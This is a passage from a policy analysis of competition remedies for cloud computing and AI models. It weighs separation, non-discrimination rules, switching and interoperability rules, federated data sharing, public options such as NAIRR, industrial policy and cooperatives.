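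Double markups disappear if many applications compete, because competition pushes the price back down to $13. They are therefore a weaker objection to separating the cloud from applications than to separating it from frontier models, which have few makers. Companies can also avoid them by contract, for instance with discounts for large purchases. But Ramzanali would ban cloud companies' discounts for committed spending, because they make customers reluctant to leave. A government that adopted both of his proposals would lose one way of keeping prices down.

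Separation could also mean losing economies of scope, the savings from running two businesses together. A cloud company can train its own models on computers that would otherwise stand idle, and can design its data centers around those models. Narechania and Sitaraman take such benefits seriously for chips and the cloud, and similar benefits could exist one layer higher. A broad ban would also cut off investments like the $8 billion that Amazon had put into Anthropic by 2025. However, Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* notes that internet start-ups and network builders were mostly separate during the dot-com boom. This shows that an industry can grow quickly without integration, but it doesn't show how much integration would have saved.

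### The "Inference Bottleneck" model

The most detailed case for conduct rules over separation comes from the economist Gaston Besanson. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper from April, models a company that sells access to an AI model and also has its own application. The company can give rival applications slower or less reliable service. This moves customers to its own application, but it also loses access fees when rivals leave. In the model, the company gives rivals worse service than itself when

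α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the model's service, m is the profit margin on the company's own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly entry responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality rivals receive. Discrimination pays when the application is profitable and access fees are low, which is the same incentive that the $7 cap created.

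Besanson assumes a single provider, identical rivals and a standard (logit) formula for customer demand, but acknowledges that the real market has three large providers. Software that lets developers switch between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Besanson's model also concerns the quality of AI services, so it does not show how to regulate the price of cloud computing.

The figures for particular companies, which Besanson presents as illustrations, are unreliable. Besanson puts Google's quality gap at about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the paper's formula for the quality a company gives itself is α · m · S · (1 − S), divided by a cost factor that Besanson sets at 1. For Google, α is 0.8, m is 0.4, and S · (1 − S) is at most 0.25, so the quality it gives itself is at most 0.08. Since rivals' quality cannot fall below zero, the gap is also at most 0.08.

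Besanson recommends that large providers give rivals equal quality and fair terms, and keep records of how their assistants choose between the provider's own services and others'. Besanson would let providers restrict their most capable models for safety reasons if they published those reasons, did not exclude competitors on commercial grounds and explained what would have to happen before a wider release. Besanson judges that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, when it gave only about a dozen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview.

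Besanson calls separation a "last resort" because it "destroys economies of scope", but that judgment comes from a table of pros and cons, and none of the paper's mathematical results supports it. In the model, separation would reduce m to zero and remove the incentive to discriminate. The company calculations set economies of scope to zero, so they cannot show how much separation would cost.

The paper is more useful on enforcement. Besanson suggests that auditors send identical requests through a company's own product and through the access it sells to others, and compare speed and errors over several months. This would partly answer Narechania and Sitaraman's worry that equal treatment is hard to police. Besanson would allow a margin for differences with innocent causes, since a finished product has other software around the model.

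### Supporters and lawmakers

The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further than Narechania and Sitaraman. Its options include keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, keeping model companies out of other AI markets, and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Sitaraman's university, and thanks Sitaraman in both papers, so his support is more a continuation of the original project than an independent endorsement. He also lists researchers at the Open Markets Institute and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology among those who have discussed or called for separation in the cloud.

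Ramzanali gives examples of separation laws in industries such as railroads and banking, but names no government that has applied one to cloud or AI companies. The closest American attempt was the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which Congress did not pass. It would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest, and would probably have covered Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

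Equal treatment for AI models was also still a proposal in May 2026, when *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) called for a ban on unjust discrimination by model providers. Tom Wheeler is a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute to a Federal Trade Commission rule, which they expect companies to challenge in court, and they doubt companies would bind themselves voluntarily.

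## Interoperability, public options, industrial policy and cooperatives

Separation and equal treatment control how a dominant company behaves toward the businesses that depend on it. Narechania and Sitaraman's remaining tools are meant to reduce that dependence, by making a supplier easier to leave or by adding a new one.

### From phone numbers to clouds

Changing telephone companies used to mean giving up your number and telling everyone you knew about the new one. In 1996 Congress required local phone companies to let departing customers keep their numbers, so rivals had to work together on a system for transferring them. Companies also had to connect their networks, so that customers of the smallest could call customers of the largest.

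A hypothetical example shows how such rules affect prices. A business spends $1 million a year on cloud computing, plans two years ahead and would have to spend $400,000 to switch providers. A competitor must undercut the current provider by more than 20 percent to win the business over. If a portability rule lowers the cost of switching to $100,000, a discount of just over 5 percent is enough.

A phone number is easy to move between carriers because they all use it the same way, but software written for one cloud may not run on another. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of a developer who wants to train a model on one cloud and run it on another. They point to "Sky Computing", a 2021 proposal by computer scientists Ion Stoica and Scott Shenker for software that would sit between customers and clouds and send each job to whichever cloud suited it.

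The European Union has gone furthest in making it easier to switch cloud providers. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, providers can require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. Sellers of raw computing power must help the customer get comparable results on the new cloud. Sellers of more complete services must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. Google, AWS and Microsoft dropped their data-transfer fees for departing customers in early 2024.

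Despite the ban, providers may still charge for data transfers, at cost, when a customer uses two clouds side by side, like the developer who trains a model on one cloud and runs it on another. Under the Act, customers must also still pay to rewrite their own software, which could be most of the $400,000 in the example.

In Britain, Ofcom referred the cloud market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. The CMA's inquiry concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on rented computing, and that fewer than 1 percent of customers switched each year. The inquiry imposed no rules itself, but recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules of conduct for each. The United States has no federal law on cloud switching like the EU's.

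### A common API for models

An application built on an OpenAI model sends its requests in OpenAI's format. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that the developer could send the same requests to a model from Google or a new company. American copyright law is fairly favorable to this idea. In 2021 the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse part of Oracle's Java API in Android, and warned that enforcing the copyright would make that code "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs."

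Companies have already done much of this without a mandate. Many model developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and application developers can also reach models through services such as OpenRouter. The remaining obstacles to switching are harder to regulate. Another model may respond differently to the same instructions, so application developers have to retest their products. They also can't move a model fine-tuned on OpenAI's servers elsewhere. A compulsory format could also delay new features that it doesn't support. The case for a mandate is therefore weaker for models than for clouds.

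### Federated learning and the incentive to gather data

Federated learning is a way for several organizations to train one model while each keeps its data. A coordinator sends everyone the current model, each participant trains it on its own data, and all of them send back the altered parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behavior). In the simplest version, the coordinator takes a weighted average:

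new model = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of parameters that participant k returns, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples for all participants, so a company with nine-tenths of the examples has nine-tenths of the weight. The process then repeats.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that lawmakers might require competitors to train a shared model together. Every application that uses the model would then help improve it and benefit from the improvements, and the company with the most popular application would lose its private advantage. The same rules could require companies to share their tools for removing duplicates and personal information from data. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that reliable anonymization is difficult.

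The method suits hospitals that want a joint diagnostic model but cannot release their records. It suits today's foundation models less well. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, every participant would have to send two terabytes in each round unless it compressed the updates. Researchers have reduced the traffic by exchanging updates less often, so this obstacle may shrink. A bigger difficulty is that competitors would have to agree on one design. They now compete partly by building different models, so sharing one would end some of that competition. Sitaraman and Narechania warn in their policy brief that errors in a foundation model could spread widely if only one firm offers it. As Goldstein and Salib argue, usage data also matters less now that developers rely more on problems with checkable answers.

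Requiring companies to share data can also discourage them from gathering it. Suppose a data set costs $10 million and would bring its owner $16 million, of which $12 million comes from people new to AI and $4 million from competitors' customers. If three equal competitors get the same improvement, no customers switch companies, and each of the four companies gets a quarter of the new business, or $3 million. The data set is still worth $12 million to the industry, more than it costs, but no company will pay for it alone. The problem is greatest for data that companies buy or pay experts to create. Records of ordinary use cost little to collect, so a sharing rule limited to them would discourage less data gathering. Lawmakers could also require companies to pay for the data others contribute.

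Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that sharing data would work better than breaking up dominant developers. They simulate a market with four model developers, one of which starts with 10 percent more data. The outcome depends on the ratio of η, the rate at which use of a model produces training data, to μ, the rate at which that data goes out of date. When the ratio is below about 1.5, the leader's advantage fades and the HHI settles near 2,500, the score of four equal firms. Above 1.5, the leader takes almost the whole market. Zhang and Zhang conclude that a breakup would fail above this threshold because one of the new companies would pull ahead, whereas a duty to share feedback data would lower the leader's η and could bring the ratio back below the threshold.

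They varied the ratio and interpreted a lower value as the effect of sharing, without simulating a breakup or a sharing rule. This assumes that companies would keep gathering data as before. They chose the baseline ratio of 1.2 to stay below the threshold, so it does not show which side of the threshold the real industry is on. In the model, a developer that falls behind loses value faster than the leader. If this effect is strong, the market still concentrates even without the loop, only more slowly. The breakups in question would divide one developer into several, so the result does not apply to separating clouds from models.

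### What a public cloud could do to prices

A public option for computing would be a cloud that government runs alongside the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman expect it to push private providers to lower prices and improve quality, and to serve people whom the private market leaves out, as a public grocery store does in a town without shops. They also expect private competition to keep the public service efficient, citing a 1977 study of Minneapolis, where the city's own garbage collectors became more productive after private collectors began to compete with them. Sitaraman later added that government needs computing for itself, and that when few companies bid, it faces higher prices, worse service and delays.

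Narechania and Sitaraman write that public options can help by "setting a price floor". A price floor normally means a minimum, but a public option would limit how much private clouds can charge. Suppose private clouds charge $10 for computing that costs them $6, and a public cloud opens at $7. A private cloud that kept its price at $10 would lose every customer who could move for less than $3. Narechania and Sitaraman probably meant a benchmark. Narechania, in *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, writes that public clouds would "set fair pricing baselines".

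A public cloud's pressure on prices depends on its size and on whether it accepts commercial customers. If it has room for only 5 percent of customers, it will soon have a waiting list, and the other 95 percent will go on paying about $10. If taxpayers cover its losses so that it can charge $4, small private clouds may fail before Amazon's does. Narechania and Sitaraman claim only that a public cloud would "marginally increase competition".

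### The National AI Research Resource

The main American candidate for a public option is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers free computing, data and training. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that NAIRR is a true public option if it owns computing capacity, but that if it mostly buys time from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it may strengthen the companies it was supposed to offer an alternative to. The official 2023 plan left this open, because it listed commercial clouds among the possible resources and did not say whether the government would run the proposed supercomputer.

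By late 2026 NAIRR combined public and private resources. Some of its computing comes from publicly funded supercomputers, including those at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF also counts more than 25 private partners, and UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* lists credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among the benefits. *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch, 2024) reports that NSF paid in 2024 for technical support to help NAIRR researchers use Nvidia's cloud. A draft House bill would let NAIRR accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Donated services save public money, but young researchers who use them learn to work with the donor's tools.

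NAIRR is becoming permanent in practice, though its legal basis is unsettled. In July 2023, members of Congress first proposed a law to establish it. Senators introduced a new version in April 2026, and by June the House bill had passed the full committee, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for NAIRR. By then, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The award pays for management and coordination and cannot be used to buy infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

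The NAIRR pilot's computing capacity is small by industry standards. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated in 2024 that the total was equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5 percent of that and was due to close in October 2024, which would leave the equivalent of about 600. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. The Texas center's new machine, Horizon, has 4,000 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA. Even if each Blackwell chip does the work of three H100s, Horizon has about 3 percent of the capacity that Meta planned for 2024, and AI researchers will share it with scientists in other fields.

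The gap in spending is even larger. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet 2026) describes NSF's newest program, which offers $100 million for ten regional computing hubs. The hubs and the operations center together come to $135 million, less than Meta's average daily capital spending in 2025 (about $72 billion for the year). NAIRR widens access for researchers but puts almost no pressure on commercial prices, because it sells nothing and is too small to take many customers from the private clouds.

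The Energy Department's plans are larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* describes machines with more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in total, mainly for scientific work. Oracle is to build two of them. Such machines make government less dependent on the three largest cloud providers, but no less dependent on Nvidia. The EU's "AI factories" also give start-ups and small companies access to public supercomputers, which is closer to what Narechania and Sitaraman had in mind.

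They also want public options for data, so that start-ups need not rely on data held by the largest companies. In 2026 NSF announced $83 million for shared research data systems. Data is easier to share than computing power because one user's copy leaves no less for others. But large companies can usually copy public data too, so it helps newcomers enter the market without giving them an advantage over those companies.

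### Subsidies and government purchasing

Congress committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programs in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, mainly to reduce reliance on foreign factories. Narechania and Sitaraman ask whether such money will go to the companies that already lead. They want officials to consider competition when choosing among applicants. They note that the Commerce Department aimed for at least two large manufacturing clusters but did not require that two independent companies run them. They also cite Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found in Chinese data that industrial policy raised productivity more when it favored competitive industries or spread support among firms.

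The largest manufacturing awards went to established giants: Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. This was hard to avoid, because almost no other company can make advanced chips. The awards differ in their effect on competition. TSMC's factories in Arizona make the chip supply less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan but leave TSMC as dominant as before. Intel is new to large-scale contract manufacturing, so funding it could give chip designers a second or third choice. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had not yet paid, which gives it a financial reason to favor Intel over future applicants.

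Government can also influence the market as a customer. In a 2023 draft memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies that their AI purchases should promote competition and not "improperly entrench incumbents". The Trump administration kept part of this approach in its own purchasing rules, issued in April 2025. Under those rules, agencies must avoid depending on one vendor, for example by asking for portable data and models and clear prices. These rules need no new statute, but they bind only companies that want federal contracts, and a later administration can withdraw them.

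### Firms that belong to their users

A cooperative is a firm that its customers, workers or suppliers own and control. American examples include the hardware chain Ace and the dairy company Land O'Lakes. A customer-owned monopoly has little reason to overcharge. If it charges $10 for computing that costs $6 to provide, the extra $4 goes back to the customers who paid it. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on research by Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler into early nineteenth-century turnpikes, canals and banks, many of which held legal monopolies. Their main users were often their shareholders, and voting rules limited the power of large investors. Hansmann argues that cooperatives can avoid both the costs of monopoly and the costs of having regulators set prices.

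Narechania and Sitaraman's most concrete proposal is a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own and run together. Members could develop ideas there without fearing that a large platform would copy their work or raise its prices. The authors also imagine a model whose users govern it, and one in which people earn a share by contributing data.

The main obstacle for a cooperative is money, because it cannot raise billions from outside investors without giving them some claim on its profits or decisions. Rural electric cooperatives faced the same problem in the 1930s, and federal loans solved it. Members would also have to agree on who gets scarce chips, which is harder than sharing electricity because a single training run can occupy a whole machine for weeks. A cooperative that pays for data would need some way to measure what each contribution was worth.

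NSF's regional hubs partly resemble the proposed research cloud. NSF describes them as regional partnerships that include state and local governments, not as user-owned firms. Empire AI, a New York consortium that began in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private commitments, resembles the proposal more closely. Its member universities help fund and run a shared computing center that their researchers use.
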